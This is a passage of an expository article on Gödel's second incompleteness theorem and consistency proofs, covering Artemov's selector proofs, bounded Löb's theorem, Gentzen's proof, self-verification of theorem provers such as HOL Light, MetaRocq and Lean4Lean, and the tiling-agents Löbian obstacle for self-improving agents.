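2. Suppose g does code a proof of "0 = 1". Then T is inconsistent and proves every statement, including C(g). So again □C(g).

The second case shows why the result is weak. Even if g did code a contradiction, T would still prove that it did not. Heck points out that IΣ₁, the modest system from the proof of the second theorem, proves the same result for every theory containing a small amount of arithmetic, including PA with "0 = 1" added as an axiom. The result therefore cannot be used to tell a consistent system from an inconsistent one.

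Deriving Con(T) from this result within T would require inferring C(g) from □C(g) for an arbitrary g, which takes a form of the soundness schema. For a particular number, such as 12,150, this step is unnecessary because T can prove C(12,150) directly from the checker's computation, but this method doesn't work for all numbers at once. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) explains the gap using structures with extra "infinite" elements, like those that satisfy the unsound system T*. In such structures, C(n) can hold for every ordinary number n and still fail for an infinite element.

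Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows exactly what the result establishes. For any property F that a program can check, a weak base system can prove that "for every g, □F(g)" is equivalent to "if T is consistent, then F(g) holds for every g". When F is C, the right-hand side becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", so T can prove the result, but the result gives no reason to believe that T is consistent. Nik Weaver nevertheless uses it in a proposal for chains of successors, described below.

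### Artemov's argument

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that PA does prove its own consistency, when consistency is properly understood. He published his first complete version of the argument in 2019. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov writes that Hilbert treated consistency as an infinite series of claims, one for each derivation D, that D does not contain a contradiction. A consistency proof in Hilbert's sense consists of an operation that takes any derivation and produces a proof that it is free of contradictions, and a proof that the operation always succeeds. Artemov calls the operation a selector and the pair a selector proof.

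His selector for PA relies on partial definitions of truth. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences, but for each n it can define truth for sentences of complexity up to n, roughly the number of alternations between "for every" and "there is". Given a derivation D, the selector works as follows:

1. Calculate a number n large enough to cover every formula in D.
2. Construct the truth definition for formulas of complexity up to n.
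3. Prove in PA that the axioms used in D are true by this definition, and that each rule leads from true formulas to true formulas.
4. Prove in PA that "0 = 1" is not true by this definition, and conclude that it does not occur in D.

PA also proves that this procedure works for every derivation D. But no single truth definition covers all derivations, so the steps do not combine into a proof of Con(PA).

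Artemov argues that mathematicians already accept proofs of this form. To show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a formula for the coefficients and show that, for any two polynomials, arithmetic proves the resulting equation. He also discusses Moshe Vardi's question about the system that combines every finite stage of adding consistency statements to PA. Any derivation in this system uses axioms from only finitely many stages, and an axiom from the next stage states that those stages are consistent. Artemov accepts this as a selector proof that the whole system is consistent, even though the system cannot prove its own Con sentence.

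*Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) uses a result of Gadsby's to describe which consistency proofs the second theorem rules out. A selector proof is compact if all the proofs that the selector produces use axioms from one finite part of PA, and PA can prove that they do. PA can prove that each of its finite parts is sound, so it could derive Con(PA) from a compact proof that C(g) holds in each case. The second theorem therefore rules out compact consistency proofs. Artemov's proof is not compact, because its selector needs more and more of PA's induction axioms as the formulas in D become more complex.

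### Objections to Artemov's argument

The mathematics is largely uncontroversial, but people disagree about whether it amounts to a consistency proof. In the 2019 mailing-list discussion, Timothy Chow, who had not worked through the details, wrote that "this kind of thing has been known for a long time".

Artemov (2019) argues that Con(PA) is too strong. PA cannot define the ordinary natural numbers, so in structures with infinite elements, "for every number" in Con(PA) covers those elements too. He points out that any code for a contradiction in such a structure is infinite, whereas every real derivation has a finite code. He concludes that the second theorem does not concern real derivations.

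In *Forward: Provability of Consistency* (2019), Heck replies that these structures help determine whether PA proves Con(PA) but do not affect what Con(PA) means. As a statement about the ordinary natural numbers, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. Heck compares it with the Paris-Harrington theorem, a true statement about finite combinatorics that PA cannot prove. This theorem also fails in some structures with infinite elements, yet nobody concludes that its usual formula expresses something else. I find no answer to this comparison in the later papers.

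The infinite elements enter both the consistency statement and the Paris-Harrington theorem through the words "for every number", even though, as Artemov could point out, only the consistency statement is about derivations.

Another objection is that Artemov's theorem adds nothing to the two-case result above, which holds even for inconsistent theories. Artemov called this a misunderstanding because he had himself rejected that result as a consistency proof. Heck replied that Artemov's proof is just an informal proof of the same result.

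The latest version of the argument, Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026), responds to this by distinguishing good selectors from "gerrymandered" ones. A gerrymandered selector follows the two cases, so given a real proof of "0 = 1", it would use that contradiction to "prove" that no such proof exists. Artemov therefore requires an informal mathematical proof of consistency first, and uses the formal version only to confirm that the informal proof assumes nothing beyond PA. He concedes that this takes informal judgement, but notes that the usual reading of the second theorem does too, because someone has to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's sentence does not.

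This is a reasonable defence of the argument as mathematics for people, but a program that only checks formal proofs cannot apply the distinction. Both selectors lead to theorems of the same form, and a theorem of that form exists for PA with "0 = 1" added. The paper also claims that formal systems face "no intrinsic logical barrier preventing self-verification of their actual derivations". This is true for a derivation that already exists, but not very useful, since anyone can see whether its last line is "0 = 1". A program replacing its checker has to approve derivations that nobody has written yet.

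PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently and that Artemov accepts. By Gadsby's equivalence, such a proof would let PA show that if PA is consistent, so is PA + Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency. Grobner extends selector proofs to ZF, a standard system of set theory, but he values them for their computational content, not as a challenge to Gödel's theorem.

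### Proofs of limited length

A real checker has limited time and memory, so its designer might only need to rule out contradictions with proofs up to a certain length. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, it proves Con(T, n) for each particular n, because there are only finitely many texts to check. Checking them one by one quickly becomes impractical, however, since an alphabet of 20 symbols gives more than 10¹³⁰ texts of length 100.

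Much shorter proofs exist. Pavel Pudlák showed that PA can prove Con(PA, n) with a proof whose length is at most polynomial in n. Harvey Friedman had earlier shown that the length must be at least n^ε for some fixed ε greater than 0, as *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) attributes the reduction in length to a partial truth definition, which handles all the short proofs together.

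*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) points out that Friedman's lower bound implies the second theorem. If T proved Con(T), it could prove Con(T, n) by substituting n into the general statement. Since n takes about log n digits in binary, the whole proof would have a length roughly proportional to log n. For large n this is less than n^ε, which contradicts the lower bound.

For any fixed n, PA can even prove that its proofs of at most n symbols are sound. The formulas in these proofs have limited complexity, so one partial truth definition covers them all, and PA can prove that everything with such a proof is true by that definition. A program that never reads proofs longer than n symbols could in principle certify a successor with the same limit. But the certificate may be longer than n symbols, and then the program's checker could not read it. Friedman's bound does not rule out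 a shorter certificate if ε is less than 1, but Pudlák's polynomial bound does not guarantee one.

Proving consistency up to the same limit in a different system may require longer proofs. Pudlák conjectures that some weaker systems have no polynomial-length proofs of Con(PA, n). A proof in such a system would then rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), he also conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements for T + Con(T).

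The obstacle returns if the program wants one proof that covers every limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let φ(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows sufficiently fast compared with log k. Roughly, the theorem is:

Suppose T proves that, for all large k, φ(k) holds if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then T proves φ(k) for all large k.

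Taking φ(k) to be "0 = 1" shows how this relates to the second theorem. For each fixed limit, T can prove that "0 = 1" has no proof within the limit. If T proved this in a single theorem covering all large limits, it would also prove "0 = 1".

Critch uses the bounded version of Löb's theorem to make programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two copies of a program can read each other's source code, and each cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will. A short proof that both cooperate would therefore make them cooperate, and from this conditional the bounded theorem gives a proof that they do. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes this as a way of using Löb's theorem instead of avoiding it. It works because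 whether the programs cooperate depends on the proof, whereas a proof system's consistency does not depend on whether anyone proves it.

### Gentzen's proof

Gentzen's proof establishes the full statement Con(PA) by induction along the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinals run 0, 1, 2 and so on, then ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, ω² and ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the first one beyond all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Any sequence of ordinals that keeps decreasing must end after finitely many steps. For example, a step down from ω leads to an ordinary number, perhaps a million, from which only finitely many further steps are possible.

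Gentzen's method assigns an ordinal below ε₀ to each derivation in PA and gives a procedure that would turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating the procedure would produce an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends, so no derivation of a contradiction exists. Finite expressions can represent the ordinals below ε₀, so the assignment and the procedure need only elementary reasoning about finite texts. The only step PA cannot prove is that every decreasing sequence of these ordinals ends.

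PA also comes close to proving this claim. Gentzen showed that PA proves the corresponding induction principle up to each particular ordinal below ε₀. Gadsby notes that a weak system can prove this fact about PA in general, so PA proves that every instance is provable. As with C(g), PA cannot get from the provability of every instance to the general principle.

A program whose checker uses PA therefore could not accept Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent. It could if the checker also had induction up to ε₀ as an axiom, but to prove that stronger system consistent by the same method, the program would need induction along larger ordinals.

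## Which rewrites of a proof system can be certified, and which cannot?

A program that cannot prove its own system T consistent may still be able to prove something useful about a replacement, T′. What it can prove depends mainly on how the theorems of T′ compare with those of T. The table assumes that T is sound.

| Rewrite | Example | What T can prove about T′ | What T cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
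| Faster checker for the same theorems | Milawa's later checkers | T′ accepts only what T proves | T′ is consistent |
| Much weaker system | ZFC to PA | T′ is consistent, and its arithmetic is sound | T′ proves everything that T does |
| New axiom that T can model | ZF to ZFC | If T is consistent, so is T′ | T′ is consistent |
| T plus its own consistency sentence | PA to PA + Con(PA) | T′ proves everything that T does | Even "if T is consistent, so is T′" |

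### Faithful rewrites

A rewrite is faithful if T proves that T′ accepts only statements T also proves, which is the fidelity claim Milawa requires. Designers usually prove this by showing how to expand new proofs into old ones. Suppose the new checker lets a user reorder a sum of a thousand terms in one step, while the old one needs thousands of applications of the basic laws of addition. The designer describes a procedure that lists those applications for any given sum, then proves that the procedure always finishes and that the old checker accepts its output. Nobody has to run the procedure, and the proof doesn't depend on the axioms being true.

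If T is consistent, a faithful T′ is consistent too, and T can prove this conditional. But if T′ also keeps all the theorems of T, and T can prove that it does, then Con(T′) is equivalent to Con(T), and a consistent T can prove neither.

A proof of fidelity also depends partly on soundness, because it shows that certain proofs exist, and an unsound system can be wrong about that. The consistent but unsound system T*, described earlier, proves that it is itself inconsistent. It therefore proves that every statement has a proof in T*, and so that every checker is faithful to T*, including one that accepts "0 = 1". A program that used T* and required only fidelity would approve this checker, and would accept anything from then on. Fidelity is a safe criterion only if T proves no false claims of the form "φ has a proof". T cannot prove that it meets this condition, because the condition implies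 Con(T).

T also cannot prove some harmless rewrites faithful. Suppose the new checker accepts φ whenever it has accepted a proof of □φ. This shortcut could save a lot of work, since showing that a proof exists can be much easier than writing it out. If T is sound, the shortcut adds no new theorems, as explained earlier. To certify it, however, T would have to prove □□φ → □φ for every φ, including ⊥. By Löb's theorem, applied to the statement □⊥, T proves □□⊥ → □⊥ only if it proves □⊥. A sound T does not prove □⊥, since that would mean proving its own inconsistency. A designer who wants this shortcut has to build it in from the start.

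### Weaker systems

Besides fidelity, ZFC can prove that PA is sound. ZFC has a set of all the natural numbers, so it can define truth for every sentence of arithmetic, then prove that PA's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth. PA can also prove each finite part of itself sound. For example, the system IΣ₁ can be written with finitely many axioms, all of them theorems of PA, so a program using PA could certify a switch to IΣ₁.

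The program would lose some theorems by switching, because no finite part of PA proves everything that PA does. If one did, PA would prove itself consistent. One of the lost theorems is the certificate, which states that IΣ₁ is consistent. PA proves this but IΣ₁ does not, so the program could no longer prove the claim on which it had based its decision to switch.

Dropping an axiom does not always make a system weak enough to certify. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and ZFC cannot prove ZF consistent, because the consistency of ZF implies the consistency of ZFC. This implication is a standard example of what T can prove about a system even when it cannot prove that system consistent.

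### Adding the axiom of choice

If T can prove that T′ contains all of T, then T cannot prove T′ consistent, for the same reason that PA cannot prove ZFC consistent. But T can often prove the relative claim "if T is consistent, so is T′".

The axiom of choice states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each. In 1938 Gödel announced a proof that adding it to ZF creates no new contradiction. The argument has four steps:

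1. Define the constructible sets within ZF. They appear in stages numbered by the ordinals. The first stage is empty. Each new stage contains the subsets of the previous stage that a formula can pick out, where the formula may refer only to members of that previous stage. After infinitely many stages, a further stage collects everything so far, and the process continues.
2. Prove in ZF that all the axioms of ZF still hold if "set" means "constructible set".
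3. Prove in ZF that the axiom of choice also holds for constructible sets. Each one has a description consisting of the stage at which it first appears, a formula, and the earlier sets that the formula mentions. Ordering these descriptions, much as a dictionary orders words, gives every non-empty constructible set a first member. A function can then choose the first member each time.
4. Take any proof in ZFC and restrict all its references to sets to constructible sets. Steps 2 and 3 supply ZF proofs of the restricted axioms, and the rules of logic work as before. A ZFC proof of a contradiction would therefore turn into a ZF proof of a contradiction.

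The last step only manipulates texts, so PA can prove that if ZF is consistent, ZFC is too, without proving that either system is consistent.

Adding the axiom of choice to ZF, which gives ZFC, is a faithful rewrite for arithmetic but not for statements about sets in general. ZFC proves the axiom of choice, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZF, if consistent, does not. All the natural numbers are constructible, though, so restricting an arithmetical sentence to constructible sets doesn't change its meaning, and any arithmetical theorem of ZFC has a proof in ZF. Statements about what a program will do on a given input are arithmetical once coded as statements about numbers. A machine whose safety conditions all had this form could therefore adopt the axiom of choice and still have a proof of fidelity for every statement it acts on.

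Relative consistency without fidelity is a poor test. T can prove the second theorem, that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T). T can therefore prove that if T is consistent, so is the unsound system T*, which is T plus the axiom ¬Con(T). As explained earlier for PA, T cannot prove the same about T + Con(T). A program that required only relative consistency would therefore approve the false axiom ¬Con(T) and reject the true axiom Con(T).

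### Adding consistency or soundness as an axiom

One practical reason to want a stronger system is that it can have far shorter proofs of theorems the weaker one already proves, as Gödel observed in 1936. Con(T) and the soundness schema for T are natural candidates for new axioms, since anyone who relies on T presumably believes them.

In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Alan Turing studied the process described earlier of repeatedly adding consistency sentences. The stages are T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, starting with T₀ = T, and the system T_ω combines them all. The next stage, ω + 1, adds Con(T_ω). Writing Con(T_ω) as a formula requires a program that lists the axioms of T_ω. Different programs can list the same axioms, and T may be unable to prove that the resulting formulas are equivalent.

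Turing exploited this freedom. He showed that if every number passes some mechanical test, then some version of stage ω + 1 proves that it does. For example, Goldbach's conjecture claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and a program can check this for any particular number. Suppose a program lists the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and checks another even number before each new stage. Let U be the system with all the listed axioms, and let V be U plus Con(U). If the program ever finds a counterexample to the conjecture, it adds all the axioms of V to its list. The definition isn't circular, because a program can refer to its own code by the same method that produces Gödel's sentence. V then proves Goldbach's conjecture:

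1. Suppose there is a counterexample. Then U contains all the axioms of V, including Con(U).
2. U therefore proves its own consistency, and by the second theorem it is inconsistent.
3. But Con(U) is an axiom of V, so there is no counterexample.

This doesn't help anyone find out whether the conjecture is true, because one must already know that it holds to know that V is a legitimate stage. If the conjecture is true, the program never finds a counterexample, and U has the same axioms as the ordinary T_ω. If it is false, U and V are both inconsistent, and V still proves the conjecture.

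Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result to every true sentence of arithmetic in 1962. Repeatedly adding the soundness schema is not enough for this. When T is sound, each instance "if □φ, then φ" follows either from φ, if T proves it, or from ¬□φ, if T does not. The sentence ¬□φ states that every number passes a mechanical test, namely that it does not code a proof of φ. So the schema never leads beyond T plus all true statements of this simple kind, and together these still leave some arithmetical questions open. Feferman instead added a stronger principle at each stage, known as uniform reflection. For each property F, it states:

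for every number n, if T proves F(n), then F(n).

If we apply this principle to the claim that n does not code a contradiction, we can infer that every case is true from the fact that each case is provable. T alone could not justify this inference.

Feferman's theorem guarantees only that each true arithmetical sentence is provable at some stage, given a suitable description of that stage. No program can decide in general which descriptions are legitimate. Nor can a program generate a sequence of sound stages that reaches every arithmetical truth, because it could then list all their theorems, and by the first incompleteness theorem that list would omit some truth.

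A self-improving machine that follows a fixed rule for adding axioms faces the same limit. If it adds the consistency sentence of its current system every hour, everything it will ever prove is provable in a single system that its designers could have installed at the start. The rule may still be sensible, since each new axiom is true if the original system T is sound. But the reason for trusting the rule comes from outside T, which cannot prove even that, if it is consistent, it will remain so after the first axiom is added.

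### Milawa and HOL Light

Developers of theorem provers have faced these limits when they tried to use provers to help verify themselves. A prover's code and its logic need separate proofs. The most important code is the kernel, the small part of a prover that alone determines what counts as a theorem.

Davis built Milawa from a series of faithful rewrites. The core checker, A, checks the proof that the next checker, B, is faithful. B checks the proof for C, and so on. The last checker is a full theorem prover, which searches for proofs using calculation and rewrite rules. It also found the proofs needed for the earlier steps and wrote them out in a format A can check. These proofs cover about 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes. The later checkers are called "sound" on the Milawa website, but there the word means faithful to A.

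The switches are safe only if the core logic is sound, which Milawa does not prove. Davis and Myreen proved it sound in HOL4, which has a stronger logic. They combined this proof with Myreen's earlier verification of a machine-code system for running Lisp, the language in which Davis wrote the kernel. The resulting theorem guarantees that every theorem Milawa prints is true when it runs on that system on an x86 processor. This guarantee relies on HOL4 and on a model of the processor.

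HOL4 has a close relative, HOL Light, whose kernel has only about 400 lines. In 2006, Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, set out to verify this kernel in HOL Light itself. He wanted to prove the logic consistent as well as check the code, and the second theorem prevented him from proving Con(HOL) in HOL. He proved two substitutes:

- HOL with an additional axiom, called I, proves that HOL is consistent.
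- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The difference is how many objects each logic needs. HOL sorts its objects into types, starting with a type for the two truth values and a type of "individuals" and building the others as types of functions. The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, one individual is enough, and every type can be a finite set. These finite sets all fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL provides.

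With the axiom of infinity, there are at least as many individuals as natural numbers. The functions from individuals to truth values correspond to sets of numbers, and there are more of these than there are numbers. The next type up is larger again, and so on without end. Proving the whole logic consistent in this way requires a collection large enough to hold all these types. HOL cannot prove that such a collection exists, but Axiom I states that one does. Harrison regards Axiom I as unproblematic because ordinary set theory proves it. The consistency proof is otherwise almost the same with and without the axiom of infinity.

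Neither theorem is about the logic HOL Light actually uses, working on its own. Harrison argues that the theorems are still useful, because nearly all the implementation bugs found in HOL provers involved renaming variables and produced contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might ignore its input x, a truth value, and return a different variable that is also named x but has another type. If a program changes the second x to a truth value without renaming either variable, the two become indistinguishable, and the constant function becomes one that returns its input. The kernel has to rename a variable to prevent this, and Harrison's proof shows that its rather complicated method is correct.

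A bug may have let HOL Light accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle, which is stronger reassurance because Isabelle has a similar logic but a very different internal design. Harrison's model did not cover the rules for introducing new definitions or a known weakness of OCaml, the programming language HOL Light is written in. OCaml allowed programs to alter text strings after creating them, which could undermine the kernel's protection.

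Later projects closed most of these gaps. In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's soundness proof to definitions. They also verified a version of the kernel written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Kumar (2016) describes both the compiler and the kernel. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented in 2022, builds on this work. Its developers proved in HOL4 that every theorem the running machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic.

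Candle's guarantee about machine code is much stronger than Harrison's result, but it is still subject to the second theorem. HOL4 and Candle use essentially the same logic, so the soundness proof for that logic must assume a sufficiently large universe of sets, as Harrison's did with axiom I. The proof that the code follows the rules does not need this assumption.

### MetaRocq

Rocq, a proof assistant called Coq until recently, has a more complicated logic in which proofs are programs. Each statement corresponds to a type, and to prove it, one writes a program that returns a value of that type. For instance, a proof of "A and B" returns a proof of A together with a proof of B. The false statement corresponds to a type with no values. The kernel checks a proof by checking that the program has the right type.

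*Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes an effort to verify a realistic type checker for Rocq in Rocq. The project, now called MetaRocq, precisely defines the type theory underlying Rocq. Sozeau and his colleagues proved that running a program does not change its type, and that the order of computation steps does not affect the result. They also proved their type checker correct and complete, meaning that it accepts all well-typed programs and no others.

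*Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) notes that these results depend on an assumption called normalisation, which is that every well-typed program eventually finishes. If a program could run forever, type checking might never finish, because the type checker often has to run two expressions to find out whether they are equal.

Normalisation also implies consistency. A proof of the false statement would be a program whose type has no values, and if the program finished, it would have to return a value of that type, which is impossible. A proof of normalisation within Rocq would therefore yield a proof that Rocq is consistent, which the second theorem rules out unless Rocq is inconsistent. In HOL Light, the theorem blocked only the proof that the logic is consistent, but in Rocq it also affects the proof that the checker works, because that proof includes the claim that the checker always gives an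 answer.

Rocq can prove normalisation for smaller type theories, which is another case of a strong system certifying a weaker one. *McTT* (2025) describes a verified kernel for a core version of Martin-Löf type theory, a simpler relative of Rocq's logic, with Rocq proofs that this theory is normalising and consistent.

MetaRocq assumes more than the second theorem forces it to. Rocq's kernel includes a guard checker, which has to reject recursive definitions that never finish, since a function defined as "f(n) = f(n)" could be given any type and would then prove any statement. Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean* that MetaRocq takes the guard condition as an axiom, and that the checker has caused soundness bugs before. More recently, the February release notes for version 9.1.1 list a fix for incorrect guard checking that led to inconsistencies (Rocq Prover, 2026). A future version of MetaRocq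 could verify the guard checker while still assuming normalisation, but nobody has finished that work.

MetaRocq is under active development, and Rocq Prover's *rocq-metarocq* (2026) lists a release for Rocq 9.2 dated 16 June. MetaRocq's type checker cannot yet handle Rocq's own standard library because it lacks some features of the full system. Even so, *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* reports that the verification exposed a bug in the official checker, which wrongly rejected some valid programs until the developers fixed it in Coq 8.14.

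### Lean4Lean

Saitou and Noguchi checked the incompleteness theorems in the proof assistant Lean, whose official kernel is written in C++. Carneiro wrote a second checker, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself so that he could also verify it in Lean. It follows the official kernel closely and is fast enough for everyday use. It took 59 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and the libraries it depends on, compared with 45 minutes for the official kernel.

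Carneiro could not expect to prove that his checker always finishes. As with Rocq, he thinks Gödel's theorem would probably prevent such a proof. In Lean's case the claim is also false, because Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a well-typed expression whose computation never ends. Carneiro therefore limited the checker to 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds, after which it stops and reports an error. That limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib.

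With the limit in place, he only has to prove that whatever the checker accepts is well-typed under Lean's rules, even if the checker gives up on some valid proofs. His proof no longer needs normalisation, so he can drop the assumption that MetaRocq had to make because of the second theorem. A self-improving program could use the same method by requiring a new checker to be right whenever it accepts a proof, but not to reach a decision on every proof.

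The verification is incomplete for other reasons. Carneiro has proved that the checker's four central functions meet their specifications. He has not yet verified the parts that add new definitions to Lean's environment or handle inductive types, the kind Lean uses to define the natural numbers. The finished part also relies on some conjectures about Lean's rules, such as the claim that any two types of the same expression are equal. Carneiro published a proof of this claim in 2019 but later found an error in it. The second theorem is not the obstacle, since some inconsistent type theories have this property.

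The soundness of Lean's logic is a separate matter. In 2019 Carneiro proved on paper that an earlier version of Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The error in the other proof does not affect this result, but the result does not directly cover some features of Lean 4. In a talk in January 2026, Carneiro reported that nobody had yet formalised the soundness proof. Even when someone does, Lean will be able to prove its own consistency only with an added assumption, such as the existence of these cardinals.

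The attempt to verify the checker also uncovered a bug in the official kernel that made Lean unsound. For each expression, the kernel stores a 20-bit number that shows whether the expression contains certain variables. When the number grew too large, the program reported an error but continued with the value 0, which means that there are no such variables. A similar fault affected the expressions that number Lean's levels of types. Nesting an operation about 17 million times around a variable could make the kernel overlook the variable, which made it possible to prove that two different levels were equal.

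Carneiro found the bug when he could not prove a theorem about this code and worked backwards from the failed proof to a contradiction. The developers have since made the kernel crash when the number overflows. His verification still uses an assumption that is false as stated, because the definition visible to Lean implies that the number always fits in 20 bits, but the correct number can be larger. The crash prevents any actual run from reaching such a case, but Lean's logic cannot account for the crash.

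## Why can an agent not approve a successor that reasons as it does?

Milawa, Candle and Lean4Lean only check proofs, and people decide what to do with the results, whereas a self-improving agent acts on the results itself. Before it installs a successor, possibly a rewritten version of its own program, it has to establish that the successor's actions will be good, which takes more than a faithful proof checker. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the problem. An agent "tiles" if its decision rule approves successors with the same rule, which approve successors of their own, and so on without end. The Löbian obstacle is that Löb's theorem prevents an agent that acts only on proofs of safety from approving a successor that uses the same proof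 system.

In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares gave a cleaner version of the argument in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They build on a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent and its future versions are part of the environment, so the agent has to work out how those versions will behave. It can then consider a radical change, such as spreading itself over many computers, in the same way as leaving its code unchanged. Earlier models such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general problem-solver, place the agent outside the world it acts on and assume that its future versions will choose well.

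### The suggester-verifier agent

The agent makes an observation o and chooses an action a. An action includes what the agent does outwardly, such as moving a robot arm, and the internal state it leaves itself in, so installing a successor is also an action. EU(o, a) is the action's expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent needs a definition of EU in the language of its proof system T, so that it can prove statements about EU in T, but it doesn't need to be able to calculate EU.

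For every observation o, a default policy d supplies an action d(o) that the designers consider acceptable, perhaps "do nothing". A second component, the suggester, tries to improve on the default. The suggester may be very clever, but nobody has to trust it, because each action it proposes must come with a proof in T of what Fallenstein and Soares call the target theorem:

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d(o)).

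In words, the proposed action is at least as good as the default. The agent takes action a if its checker accepts the proof, and takes the default action if the proof is faulty or the suggester finds none.

The designers can argue that such an agent never does worse than its default policy. It takes either the default action or one that T proves is at least as good. In the second case, the designers must also assume that what T proves is true. Anyone who already relies on T, say because T is ZFC, will readily grant this assumption, but it is the only step of the argument that the agent cannot repeat.

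Fallenstein and Soares concede that no realistic agent would use formal logic to reason about the physical world. They defend the model by arguing that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a machine that required very high confidence in its next version would probably use something like it.

### The derivation

Suppose action a installs a successor of the same design, with its own proof system T′, default policy d′ and suggester. The successor will make an observation o′ and take an action s(o′). EU′ is the expected utility at that later point. To install the successor, the parent needs a proof in T of the target theorem for a.

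| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU(o, a) is the average of EU′(o′, s(o′)) over the possible observations o′ | Action a installs the successor, which then takes the action s(o′) |
| 2 | The average of EU′(o′, d′(o′)) is at least EU(o, d(o)) | Assumption: a successor that only followed its own default would do no worse than the parent's default |
| 3 | For every o′, either T′ proves "EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, d′(o′))", or s(o′) is the default action d′(o′) | The successor's source code |
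| 4 | For every o′ and every action a′, if T′ proves "EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, d′(o′))", then EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, d′(o′)) | **Soundness schema for T′** |
| 5 | For every o′, EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, d′(o′)) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d(o)) | Lines 1, 2 and 5 |

Both averages also contain the same fixed term for the chance that interference stops the successor from working as a program that observes and then acts. This term cancels out in the comparison.

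Lines 1 and 2 are about the environment, and the parent establishes line 3 by reading code. Line 4 is the only step about logic. Without it, the parent knows that the successor will have a proof that its action is good, but cannot conclude that the action is good.

Suppose the successor keeps the parent's proof system, so that T′ is T. There are finitely many observations and actions, so line 4 is a finite list of instances of T's own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance only if it already proves that instance's conclusion. To prove line 4, T would therefore have to prove that every action open to the successor, on every observation, is at least as good as the default. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this would mean that the new default policy is the worst of all possible policies. If the successor could take even one action worse than the default, the claim is false,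 and a sound T does not prove it.

The obstacle remains even if the successor is an exact copy of the parent, or a copy with one inefficient routine replaced. The parent takes the default action because it lacks a proof, not because it has found a flaw in the successor.

### Why the parent cannot check the proofs in advance

Löb's theorem rules out line 4, but the parent could reach line 5 without line 4, because line 5 concerns only the actions the successor will actually take. If the parent could calculate s(o′) for every possible observation, it could look for its own proof that each action is good.

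MIRI's *New report* explains that a parent cannot predict the actions of a more intelligent successor in detail, because a parent that could would already be as intelligent as the successor. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and concludes that the parent must reason about its successor abstractly. According to the *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, the parent may prove general facts about the successor's actions, for example that its motors switch on only after the checker has accepted a proof, but it may not simulate the successor to find out which action it will choose.

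An example adapted from the 2013 paper shows the difference. An agent can write a number into each of two registers, which are storage cells in a computer. It receives 20 dollars if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, receives nothing if it leaves the registers empty, and loses 1,000 dollars for any other pair. By default, the registers stay empty, and the parent is considering a successor that would write the numbers.

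The parent could solve the problem itself and find that the numbers are 2 and 6. If it also proves that the successor will write 2 and 6, it can approve the successor. But the parent has then done the successor's work, which it could not do for a problem that only the successor can solve.

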